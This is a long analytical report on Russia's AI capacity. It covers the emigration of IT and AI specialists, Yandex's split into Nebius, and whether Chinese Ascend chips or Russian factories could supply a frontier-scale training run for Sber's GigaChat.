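Most IT specialists still in Russia in late 2022 planned to stay, according to HSE University's *Majority of Russian IT Specialists Do Not Plan to Relocate*. The university, a state institution in Moscow, surveyed 5,156 people online between October and December. Many of those most eager to leave had already left by then, and the sample included people who were only studying or training for IT work.

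Foreign employers hired about 5,000 Russian IT specialists in 2024, twice as many as in 2023, according to a person in the industry whom the newspaper Kommersant quoted in April 2025. Russian developers said the most active recruiters included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The digital ministry called such hires isolated cases. Some of the 5,000 may never have left Russia, but those who work remotely for foreign companies are just as unavailable to Russian employers such as Sber.

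### AI researchers

The figures for scientists are smaller and cover every field. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) used ORCID, an online register in which researchers list their employers. Among Russian researchers who changed jobs, the share moving abroad stayed at about 10% until 2021 and rose to 30% in 2022. The newspaper estimated from these records that at least 2,500 scientists had left by late 2023. People often take six to twelve months to update their profiles, so the true number was probably higher.

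*The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) used Scopus, a database of academic papers, and counted a researcher as having moved when the country they most often listed on their papers changed. By this measure, Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. Computer science and mathematics were among the worst-affected fields. This method also detects moves late, because a paper can take a year or more to appear.

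| Group | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT workers | Minister's statement | December 2022 | About 100,000 abroad (10%) |
| IT workers | Ministry's statement | April 2024 | Two thirds had returned |
| Open-source developers | GitHub profiles | February 2021 to November 2022 | 11.1% listed a new country |
| Emigrants of all professions | OutRush survey | Since summer 2023 | At most 8% had returned |
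| Scientists in all fields | ORCID profiles | 2022 to late 2023 | At least 2,500 had left |
| Active researchers in all fields | Affiliations in Scopus | 2022 to 2024 | Net loss of 0.8% a year |

A few places had severe losses that don't show up in a national average. About half the professors in St Petersburg State University's faculty of mathematics and computer science left within a year, according to *How Russian mathematics lost to the war* by T-invariant, a news site run by Russian science journalists in exile. The city's Euler Institute, which used to host mathematicians from all over the world, had to cancel nearly all its conferences.

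The best measure of lost AI talent would be the number of authors at leading AI conferences who used to list a Russian employer and now list a foreign one, but there doesn't seem to be a public count. LinkedIn, which analysts use to track AI workers elsewhere, is little help because Russia has blocked it since 2016.

Skoltech (2026) reports that, in a study of ten top conferences, its researchers made about 20% of Russia's contribution from 2020 to 2025, and that they have produced more than 300 papers since 2020. That implies very roughly 1,500 papers for the whole country over six years. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, accepts thousands a year. A fall in Russian papers wouldn't prove that researchers had emigrated, because visa rules, flight bans and payment problems also keep Russians away from conferences (Science|Business, *Publication data sees Russian science increasingly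 isolated*).

Evidence of talent loss at the companies that train large models is mostly anecdotal. An expert close to Sber's AI team told Dobrynin about a joke made by a developer of Kandinsky, the image generator that Sber launched in 2022. The developer had joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in image generation had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan. Sber still continued the project, and the 2024 paper on Kandinsky 3 has 12 authors.

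Yandex lost people from its language-model team. A source quoted in Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race* knew of at least a few who had held important positions there and gone abroad, some to OpenAI. So few departures barely affect national statistics, but they can set back a team in which only a few people know how to keep a large training run stable.

### How Yandex split in two

Yandex's leaders began to leave within weeks of the invasion. Tigran Khudaverdyan, the deputy chief executive, resigned in March 2022 after the EU sanctioned him. Elena Bunina, who ran the Russian business, left that spring. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder who already lived in Israel, stepped down as chief executive in June, when the EU sanctioned him too. He publicly condemned the war in August 2023, and the EU lifted its sanctions on him in March 2024.

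Yandex's Dutch parent company was listed in New York, but nearly all its business was in Russia. In July 2024 it finished selling that business to a group of Russian managers and investors for 475 billion roubles, or about $5.4 billion. Russian rules required foreign owners to sell at no more than half the market value. The whole company had been worth about $30 billion in late 2021.

When Yandex split, about 26,000 employees stayed with the Russian business and about 1,300 went to the foreign one, which has offices in countries such as Finland and Serbia, according to Bloomberg. The Kremlin did not nationalise Yandex outright, apparently because it feared more employees would leave.

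The foreign part, with about 5% of the staff, took the name Nebius, and Volozh returned to run it. Besides the Finnish data centre, it kept a self-driving car developer and Toloka, which organises people to label and write training data for AI models. More than 400 of its employees were engineers, many of whom had designed servers and run data centres for Yandex. Before the split was complete, Nebius had built a supercomputer from H100s that was just over twice as fast as Chervonenkis, Yandex's best machine in Russia.

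In 2025 Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing power for $17.4 billion over about five years. That total is four times Sber's AI budget for 2026. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won such a contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation would allow Russian state agencies access to its data. Miller describes the Finnish site as an example of how Russian technology could have developed.

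Russia thus lost people who know how to plan a cluster's power and cooling, connect its chips and keep it running, as well as people who design models. Yandex still has engineers who run its three older supercomputers, but those contain only 3,776 A100s in total, while their former colleagues at Nebius can gain experience on far larger machines.

### Who remains

Russia still trains excellent programmers. Its universities won every International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main world championship for student teams, from 2012 to 2020. St Petersburg State University won it again in 2025, despite the loss of so many professors. Research has also continued, and HSE University's computer scientists had 12 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2023, out of fewer than 4,000 in total, according to the university's *‘Every Article on NeurIPS Is Considered a Significant Result’* (2023).

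A company doesn't need many people to train a language model. *GigaChat Family* credits 33 people with Sber's 20-billion-parameter model from 2025. Only eight worked on pretraining, of whom five handled the data and three the training itself. Fifteen others prepared the example conversations that teach a model to behave like a chatbot. The list leaves out the infrastructure teams that the paper thanks, and GigaChat 4, with 35 times as many parameters, must have taken more people. Still, DeepSeek credited only about 200 people with V3, the model that inspired GigaChat 3. Russia has enough engineers for several teams of that size.

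The government has tried to keep IT workers in Russia. Since March 2022, young IT workers at accredited companies have been able to defer conscription, and the defence ministry exempted many IT specialists from the September 2022 mobilisation. A parliamentary committee refused scientists a similar deferment. Parliament also debated free flights home for emigrants and higher taxes for those who stayed away, but recruiters and IT workers told The Bell they expected little from either.

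Higher pay has only partly helped Russia keep its AI specialists. One of Mironenko's sources says a skilled developer can live very well in Russia, but that neither the money nor the professional satisfaction compares with what the West offers. Equipment shortages are also a reason to leave. One expert told Fortune (2022) that many specialists had to choose between staying in Russia and working with the infrastructure they were used to.

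The state also pays for AI research at universities. Slides from Russia's Ministry of Economic Development list 13 leading research centres in AI and place Russia among the countries trying to catch up with the United States and China. According to HSE University, the government began selecting new centres in 2025 to develop and adapt large foundation models. Those centres can train researchers, but they can't teach anyone to run a large cluster without having one.

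### Competition from the arms industry

Military work draws on some of the same graduates. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) reports that two of the country's best technical universities, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and ITMO in St Petersburg, have set up centres for swarms of drones that coordinate their flight. The defence ministry opened its own drone technology centre, Rubicon, in August 2024. Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter, heads the AI institute at Moscow State University and has named drones and the oil and gas industry as its main applications.

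There is no good public figure for how many AI specialists this work employs. It mostly needs people who can make a small model running on a cheap chip recognise terrain or a target, which is a different job from training a language model on thousands of large chips. New graduates could most easily learn either job, so Sber and Yandex probably lose more potential recruits than experienced staff to the arms industry.

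### Talent or chips?

One argument that talent is the main constraint comes from Mironenko's sources, who say that few people anywhere can create something revolutionary in AI and that most of them already work for OpenAI or its American rivals. A comparison with DeepSeek supports this view. In 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Russia probably had about 10,000 H100-equivalents soon afterwards, but Sber needed almost another year to release a model of that size, and it borrowed much of V3's design. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DeepSeek also owned many more chips for experiments, but it does suggest that better researchers could have achieved more with the chips Russia had.

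T-invariant takes the opposite view, arguing that Russia has plenty of intellectual resources and that the main training software is free, but that gray imports are too small and unreliable to support the most advanced models. Kiselev blames weak property rights and courts rather than directly blaming either shortage. He says they drive away both entrepreneurs and capital, which would help explain why Nebius is in Amsterdam.

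For a frontier-scale run, chips probably matter more than talent. If every emigrant returned and the team achieved 60% utilisation instead of the usual 40%, the yardstick run would still take about 16 months on 20,000 H100s and occupy nearly every AI chip in the country. If Russia instead had 145,000 H100s but a weak team that achieved only 15%, the run would take just under nine months, though the model might well be disappointing.

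Talent matters more at the scale Russia can reach now, because Sber can already afford the computing for another model like GigaChat 4. The quality of the next model therefore depends heavily on its data, design and later training. OpenAI and Alibaba want to hire the people who make those decisions.

Running 100,000 chips together is a separate skill, and engineers can learn only part of it from papers or small clusters. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 1,400 chips would stop about once every 36 hours. If each restart took ten minutes, the cluster would lose about half a percent of its time, which its owner would hardly notice. The yardstick cluster would stop about every twenty minutes and lose about a third of its time to the same restarts. Its operators would need software that finds and replaces the faulty part within seconds, and they could test that software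 properly only on a cluster large enough to fail that often.

A company with enough money and chips can hire people who already have this experience. xAI set up its first 100,000 H100s in 122 days in 2024, about a year after its founding, with help from the companies that made the equipment. Sber would find this much harder even with the chips, because most engineers who have worked at that scale are in the United States, and American sanctions make it illegal for them to work for Sber.

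## Could Chinese or Russian-made chips close the gap?

Chinese chips could help Sber serve its users and perhaps train a model several times larger than GigaChat 4, but China is unlikely to spare enough of them for a frontier-scale run. At 40% utilisation, the yardstick run would need about 265,000 of the newest training chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. That is most of the number Huawei probably made in 2026, and Chinese companies have already ordered more of its chips than it can deliver. Russian factories cannot make comparable chips.

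### Gref's hope

Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, accompanied Vladimir Putin to Beijing in May 2026 and told Russian television that he hoped to be able to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not say which ones (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*).

His later remarks suggest that few of the chips had arrived, since he would probably have sounded more hopeful if the bank had just received thousands of them. In September he told a Sber conference that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist. He argued that success now goes to whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing capacity (reported by the radio station Govorit Moskva).

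Kommersant reported that Gref also thinks Chinese companies face no limit on capacity. They have far more than Sber, but a chip shortage in China is the main reason Sber may not get any Chinese chips.

### The Ascend 950PR and 950DT

The 2026 generation of Huawei's Ascend AI chips comes in two versions built around the same processor. The 950PR is meant for running models and went into mass production early in the year. The 950DT, due in the last quarter, has faster memory and suits training better.

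| | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | No native support | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 1.6 TB per second | 4 TB per second |
| Available from | 2022 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |

These are peak figures for the fastest versions. Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which has 112 gigabytes of memory and a 4-bit speed of 1.56×10^15 operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware.

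Published comparisons of the 950PR with Nvidia's chips differ largely because they use different number formats. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* places it between the H100 and the newer H200 for running models, while Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100. The 950PR is fastest in 4-bit arithmetic, which a company can use to run a finished model. The H100 can match that speed only in 8-bit arithmetic. Training normally needs 8 or 16 bits, and in those formats the Ascend is half as fast as the H100.

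The 950PR's slow memory is more of a problem when a model writes an answer than when it reads a long prompt. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every new token it writes, so memory speed limits how fast it can go. When reading a prompt, which is what Huawei designed the 950PR for, it fetches each parameter once and uses it for many tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. Training also does a great deal of arithmetic per parameter, so the 950PR could be used for it, but the chip would often be idle, waiting for data.

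Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the same time as the 950DT, joins up to 8,192. Each Huawei chip can send about a terabyte of data a second into the network, slightly more than a current Nvidia chip. But in Nvidia's rack every chip can reach every other at full speed, while in Huawei's system messages to distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested. A well-planned training run limits this problem by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well its system works with thousands of chips.

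### How many chips the yardstick run would need

Huawei rates the fastest 950DT at 5.47×10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision behind the earlier figure of 145,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, one chip delivers in 100 days

5.47×10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.9×10^21 FLOP

and 5×10^26 divided by this gives about 265,000 chips, or 33 SuperPoDs.

The real number would probably be higher. Huawei lists 58.8×10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic for a SuperPoD cabinet with 64 chips, or 0.92×10^15 per chip, which is 11% less than the fastest version of the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores, and the cabinet's figure matches the 32-core version.

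Utilisation may be lower too. In 2025 Huawei reported 30% utilisation when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model about the size of GigaChat 4, on roughly 6,000 older Ascend chips.

| Utilisation | Fastest 950DT | 950DT in Huawei's cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 265,000 chips | 298,000 chips |
| 30% | 353,000 chips | 397,000 chips |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut all these figures by up to half, as it could for the H100.

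Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, but only about 320,000 of the Ascends will be 950DTs. The yardstick run would need between 83% and 124% of the year's 950DTs. It would need about a sixth of the computing power of all the Ascends made that year, including the 950PR and the older 910C.

Epoch AI estimated production by modeling memory supplies, and the split between chip types is the least certain part of its estimate. The total is more reliable because the *Wall Street Journal* independently reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

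### The queue in China

Sber would have to compete for Huawei's chips with some of the world's largest internet companies. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, adapted to run on Chinese chips, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba hurried to order the Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). ByteDance committed $5.6 billion to the 950PR alone. At the prices reported in early 2026, 60,000 to 111,000 yuan per chip, that would buy roughly 350,000 to 625,000 chips. Huawei's target for the year was 750,000.

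The 950DT is scarcer. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly for running models, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 production. If they all came from that year's production, Huawei could not supply the yardstick run even if it turned away every other customer.

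Smaller Chinese chipmakers are no easier to buy from. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 chips and handed over some it had set aside for its own use.

Chinese government policy lengthens the queue for Chinese-made chips. A Tom's Hardware article on Huawei's AI revenue reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so demand at home shifts to Huawei. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, June 2026) describes a draft plan for a national network that would run on 80% Chinese-made chips and could be finished by 2028. James thought the plan might require more chips than Chinese factories can produce. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the export controls and predicts that China's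 chip shortage will get worse as AI models become more advanced.

As of June, Huawei was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September it had shelved its global rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, said that Chinese customers come first and that Huawei plans no expansion abroad for now, though it supplies a limited number of foreign customers (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). Sber could join them, but such customers are unlikely to get hundreds of thousands of chips.

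### Horinger as a measure of China's own capacity

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger would take about six months to complete the yardstick run, which Colossus 2 could complete in about 13 days.

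Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number from satellite images. They used the size and number of the cooling units to work out how much heat each building could shed, and assumed that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger could finish the yardstick run in just over 100 days at the top of that range and in about 13 months at the bottom.

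Even under the central estimate, China could carry out a run of this size on its own chips. But the run would occupy one of its largest sites for half a year, and Cottier and Bye found only two others that probably match it. Lending such a site to Russia would take away a large part of the computing power Chinese developers have for training.

Horinger also gives an idea of what a similar site would cost in Russia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and its computing equipment's power at 170 megawatts, or about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The yardstick cluster would cost about $11.5 billion at that rate, compared with a little over $7 billion at the rate for Amazon's site in Indiana. It would need about 300 megawatts before cooling, and Russia could supply that power more easily than the chips.

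### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Two parts of the Ascend are hard to produce in quantity, the processor itself and its memory.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processors. American and Dutch export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A processor takes about eight months to make, so chips that Sber ordered in December 2026 would arrive around August 2027 if SMIC started on them at once.

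Defects also limit the size of a processor. If they are scattered evenly over the silicon, the share of processors without a defect is roughly

exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. Suppose D is 0.3. Then 14% of processors with an area of 6.65 square centimetres would be free of defects, against 30% of those with an area of 4. These are the approximate sizes of the two pieces of silicon in the 910C and in the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them for this reason, because TSMC made many of the earlier ones and SMIC has to make the new ones.

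The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The leading suppliers are South Korean and American, and since December 2024 American rules have barred them from selling it to China. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The 950PR probably avoids the problem by using a slower type of memory that is easier to obtain. The 950DT cannot avoid it, and China's own HBM production was enough for only about 240,000 of these chips in 2026. Smuggled memory probably covered another 80,000.

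Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. The yardstick run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take 145,000 of them, or about 15%, so Huawei's growth in the next two years doesn't make Russia's request much easier to grant. That might change by 2030, when Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, and the run would take about 1% of them. But by then, a run of that size would be five years behind the frontier.

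Huawei plans to launch two faster chips in 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It plans to double performance with each generation, which would cut the number of chips needed for the yardstick run to about 130,000. But the 960 is to use the same SMIC process, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each chip, which uses up SMIC's capacity faster.

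### The price of a Chinese chip

According to TrendForce, by September 2026 Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. At that price, the 265,000 chips for the yardstick run would cost almost $10 billion, not counting servers or buildings. That is more than twice Sber's whole AI budget for 2026.

| Chip | Price | Price per H100-equivalent |
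|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Over $37,000 | About $68,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | Over $12,000 | About $28,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Over $16,000 | About $22,000 |
| H100 in the servers that reached Russia through India | About $33,000 | About $33,000 |

The 950DT, the newest Chinese training chip, costs about twice as much per unit of arithmetic as the H100s that Russian traders bought in 2024, even though the H100 price included a share of the server. For the extra money, Sber would get the 950DT's memory and, if Huawei offered it, support from a legal supplier. The older 910C looks cheap by comparison, and Horinger shows that large clusters of them exist, but the chip depends on a stock of foreign memory that is running out.

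These are prices for Chinese customers. A sanctioned buyer with few other suppliers would presumably pay more, as Russian companies already do for gray imports of Nvidia chips.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies would risk

Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration during the May visit that promises closer cooperation on AI. Helping Russia would also benefit China, because Russia would depend on Huawei for spare parts, software and the next generation of chips if it ran its models on Ascend. The cost of a few thousand chips would be small. But larger shipments would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance, and Beijing treats catching up with the United States as a national priority.

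Legal risks also discourage Huawei from selling Ascend chips to Russia. SMIC makes the chips with American equipment, so exporting them to Russia very probably requires a licence under the American foreign direct product rule. Huawei has been on Washington's export blacklist since 2019, so another violation might not worry it. Blocking sanctions would be much worse, because they would threaten the dollar payments and foreign suppliers of its phone and network businesses. Huawei has been careful in Russia before. According to Russian press reports, around the start of 2023 it closed the division there that sold equipment to companies.

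Chinese banks have been even more cautious. After the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023, the largest Chinese ones delayed or refused many payments from Russia, even in yuan. Smaller regional banks that do little business in dollars took over part of the trade, but they also risk sanctions, and the EU sanctioned two of them in July 2025. A small bank could handle a $60 million payment for a batch of chips more easily than $10 billion, which would be hard to hide and could ruin the bank if the United States reacted.

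President Trump's waiver of the new sanctions in October 2026 reduced this pressure, but the older threat to foreign banks remains. A Chinese supplier would also face the risk that American policy could change again before it delivered the chips.

### Renting chips inside China

Beijing might accept renting chips to Sber more readily than exporting them, because the hardware would stay in China and Chinese developers could use it again afterwards. Huawei's cloud service already gives carmakers access to more than 100,000 Ascend chips for training self-driving systems, according to TrendForce.

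At 40% utilisation, another run the size of GigaChat 4's pretraining would use about 1,800 of the 910Cs for 100 days, under 2% of those at Horinger. A Chinese provider could spare that many. The yardstick run would need the whole site for six months. If Huawei spread the $6.4 billion cost over four years, six months would come to about $800 million, and electricity, staff and profit would probably raise the rent above $1 billion. Sber could afford that, but Huawei would have to move its existing customers elsewhere.

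Sber would give up little secrecy by training its largest models through a Chinese provider, because it already releases their weights and trains them mostly on public text. Private customer data is more sensitive, but Sber could keep any training on it in Russia.

Renting doesn't solve the payment problem. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and ByteDance earns money around the world, so neither has much reason to risk a contract with a blocked bank. Providers that operate only in China and accept only yuan would have less to lose, but they would tend to be small.

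### Moving from Nvidia to Ascend

Sber could not copy its training system onto Ascend chips without changes. Its engineers write their models in PyTorch, which passes each operation to the chipmaker's software, called CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Huawei's. Huawei supplies an adapter that lets PyTorch use CANN, so the ordinary parts of a model need few changes, but the other parts take more work.

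To use Ascend chips, the GigaChat team would have to rewrite the 8-bit training kernels it wrote in CUDA. A kernel is fast only if it suits the chip, and an Ascend core divides work differently from an Nvidia one. The Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices and another for everything else, and the programmer has to keep both supplied with data. The team would also need fast kernels for expert routing and for GigaChat 4's two kinds of attention. Chinese developers use the same methods, so they have good reason to write some of these kernels themselves.

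The engineers would then have to divide the model among the chips again, because a layout that suits groups of eight H100s will not suit Huawei's network. Next they would need to check the arithmetic, because the two makers' chips round numbers slightly differently and a small error in one kernel may go unnoticed for days before training fails. The usual test is to train the same small model on the same data on both systems and see whether the prediction errors stay close. It makes sense to start a large run only after this test, and faulty chips and cables then cause new problems.

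Chinese laboratories with far more help than Sber could expect have struggled to train models on Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

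Huawei, however, reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, all of them active, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. Under the compute rule, that run would take 1.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the compute used to pretrain GigaChat 4. The estimate relies on Huawei's own figures, and anonymous critics have disputed the origin of some Pangu models. If the figures are right, Ascend clusters could handle runs larger than Sber's before the 950 came out, at least with Huawei's engineers in charge.

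More companies now train on Chinese chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that contains only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The company also runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham) examines whether this claim is plausible. The newsletter China AI Dispatch concludes that Meituan no longer needs imported chips for frontier-scale pretraining, but that depends on what counts as frontier-scale. If each accelerator were as fast as a 910C, Meituan's cluster would be equivalent to 38,000 H100s and would need more than a year for the yardstick run.

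The software is improving as well. Huawei's newer version, CANN Next, imitates CUDA to make switching easier, Wccftech reports. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, argues that leading laboratories care much less about CUDA than they did two years ago, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. In autumn 2026 DeepSeek published tools to help other developers use Ascend, according to ServerNews. This may help Sber more than anything Huawei does, since Sber already borrows heavily from DeepSeek's designs.

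Running a finished model on Ascend is much easier than training one. It needs fewer kernels, and a faulty server interrupts some users instead of a whole training run. In 8-bit form, GigaChat 4 needs about 708 gigabytes, so it would fit on eight Atlas 350 cards with nearly 190 gigabytes left for users' conversations. The cards would cost about $100,000. Gref may have been referring to running models, since he spoke of using Chinese chips for GigaChat and did not mention training.

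### What Russian factories can make

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, is Russia's most advanced volume chipmaker. It mostly makes chips at 180 nanometres or larger and can make some at 90, a level Intel reached in 2004. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5-nanometre-class process.

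The H100 has 80 billion transistors. At the density of Intel's 2004 processors, about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, it would cover roughly 73,000 square millimetres. Mikron makes its chips on silicon wafers 200 millimetres across, which have an area of about 31,000 square millimetres, so a single H100 made this way would take up more than two whole wafers. It would also run more slowly and use far more electricity.

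Russia hopes to reach 65 nanometres by 2030, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 25 years behind the leading edge. An H100 made with that process would need more than one of Mikron's wafers. Russia also wants to make its own lithography machines, because Western suppliers have stopped selling to it. A Zelenograd research centre and a partner in Belarus completed a 350-nanometre machine in 2025, and the centre planned a 130-nanometre one for 2026. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences have proposed a series of more advanced machines that would reach processes below 10 nanometres in the mid-2030s. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines of that class today, and it needed about two decades and thousands of suppliers to develop them.

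Russian companies used to design processors at home and have TSMC make them. Baikal Electronics had a 48-core server processor, and MCST designed the Elbrus line for the state and the military. The newest models of both used TSMC's 16-nanometre process, which the companies lost access to in 2022. These were general-purpose processors, far too slow for training large models, so they would not close the gap even if a Chinese factory took TSMC's place. Anyone with a design for an AI chip would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's best production lines.

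Russia is also weak at packaging, which means mounting the finished silicon and connecting it. In 2024 the Russian press reported that about half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective. AI chips are much harder to package because the processor and its memory stacks need thousands of tiny connections between them.

Sber has nevertheless bought into the industry. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9% of Element, a group that includes Mikron and accounts for about half of Russia's microelectronics output. Kommersant reports that Sber had raised its stake to 49.8% by the end of the summer. Sber's purchasing company has become the United Microelectronics Company, which is supposed to unite the country's chip factories and handle every stage of production. Element mainly serves the arms industry and other industrial customers. The investment could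 give Sber a secure supply of bank-card chips, controllers and power electronics, but the whole purchase cost less than a tenth of Sber's 2026 AI budget, while a modern chip factory costs $10 billion or more.

Sber is also working on a chip that uses light for some of the calculations in a neural network, and it showed a prototype at its AI Journey conference on 28 November 2026. In designs of this type, the brightness of a beam represents a number, an optical element multiplies that number by another by dimming the beam, and a detector adds several beams together. This can use very little energy and does not require the smallest transistors, which makes it attractive to Russia. The prototype performs more than a trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about a thousand times as many, so the yardstick run would take some 145 million of the prototypes. The chip would also be unsuitable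 for training because Sber intends it for running models, and optical calculations are usually too imprecise.

In October Gref promised that in 2027 Sber would show the world that a heavily sanctioned country can develop the whole technology stack, from chips to applications (Prime's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь технологический стек* (2026)). Sber may well be able to demonstrate a Russian-made chip that runs a small model, but Russia won't be able to make chips that could replace Sber's H100s until the 2030s at the earliest.

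### Three cases for Chinese supply

Russia's share of Chinese output depends mostly on a political decision in Beijing, so any forecast is partly guesswork. The cases below assume that Huawei makes about as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026 and that Russia receives its share as 950DTs, at Chinese prices. They also assume training runs of 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Case | Share of Huawei's output | 950DT chips | H100-equivalents | Cost of chips | Training run (FLOP) | Share of yardstick |
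|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1,600 | 880 | $60 million | 3×10^24 | 0.6% |
| Middle | 1% | 16,000 | 8,800 | $600 million | 3×10^25 | 6% |
| High | 5% | 80,000 | 44,000 | $3 billion | 1.5×10^26 | 30% |

In the low case, a few traders or a cautious pilot project bring in 25 cabinets' worth of chips. Sber could learn to use Ascend and serve some customers with it, but the chips would train a model with only about 60% of GigaChat 4's pretraining compute. This case is the most likely one for 2027, given Xu's statement that Chinese customers come first.

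The middle case is two full SuperPoDs, a tenth of what DeepSeek wants for its new data centre. China could spare them as a favour to Russia, and Sber could pay for them out of one year's AI budget. They would support a training run six times as large as GigaChat 4's pretraining and somewhat larger than GPT-4's, or about equal to GPT-4's at 30% utilisation.

The high case would require a quarter of the 950DTs that Huawei probably made in 2026. It would also require China to treat Russian AI as a strategic project of its own, and a bank to accept the risk of handling $3 billion. If Sber extended the training run to nine months, it would reach about four fifths of the yardstick. Renting most of Horinger would have a similar effect without any exports, but would need the same political backing.

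In the middle case, Sber might do better to use the new Ascend chips only for running GigaChat, since their software is more dependable for that than for training. That would free Nvidia chips, for which Sber already has working training code, so it could train a larger model without first rebuilding its training system.
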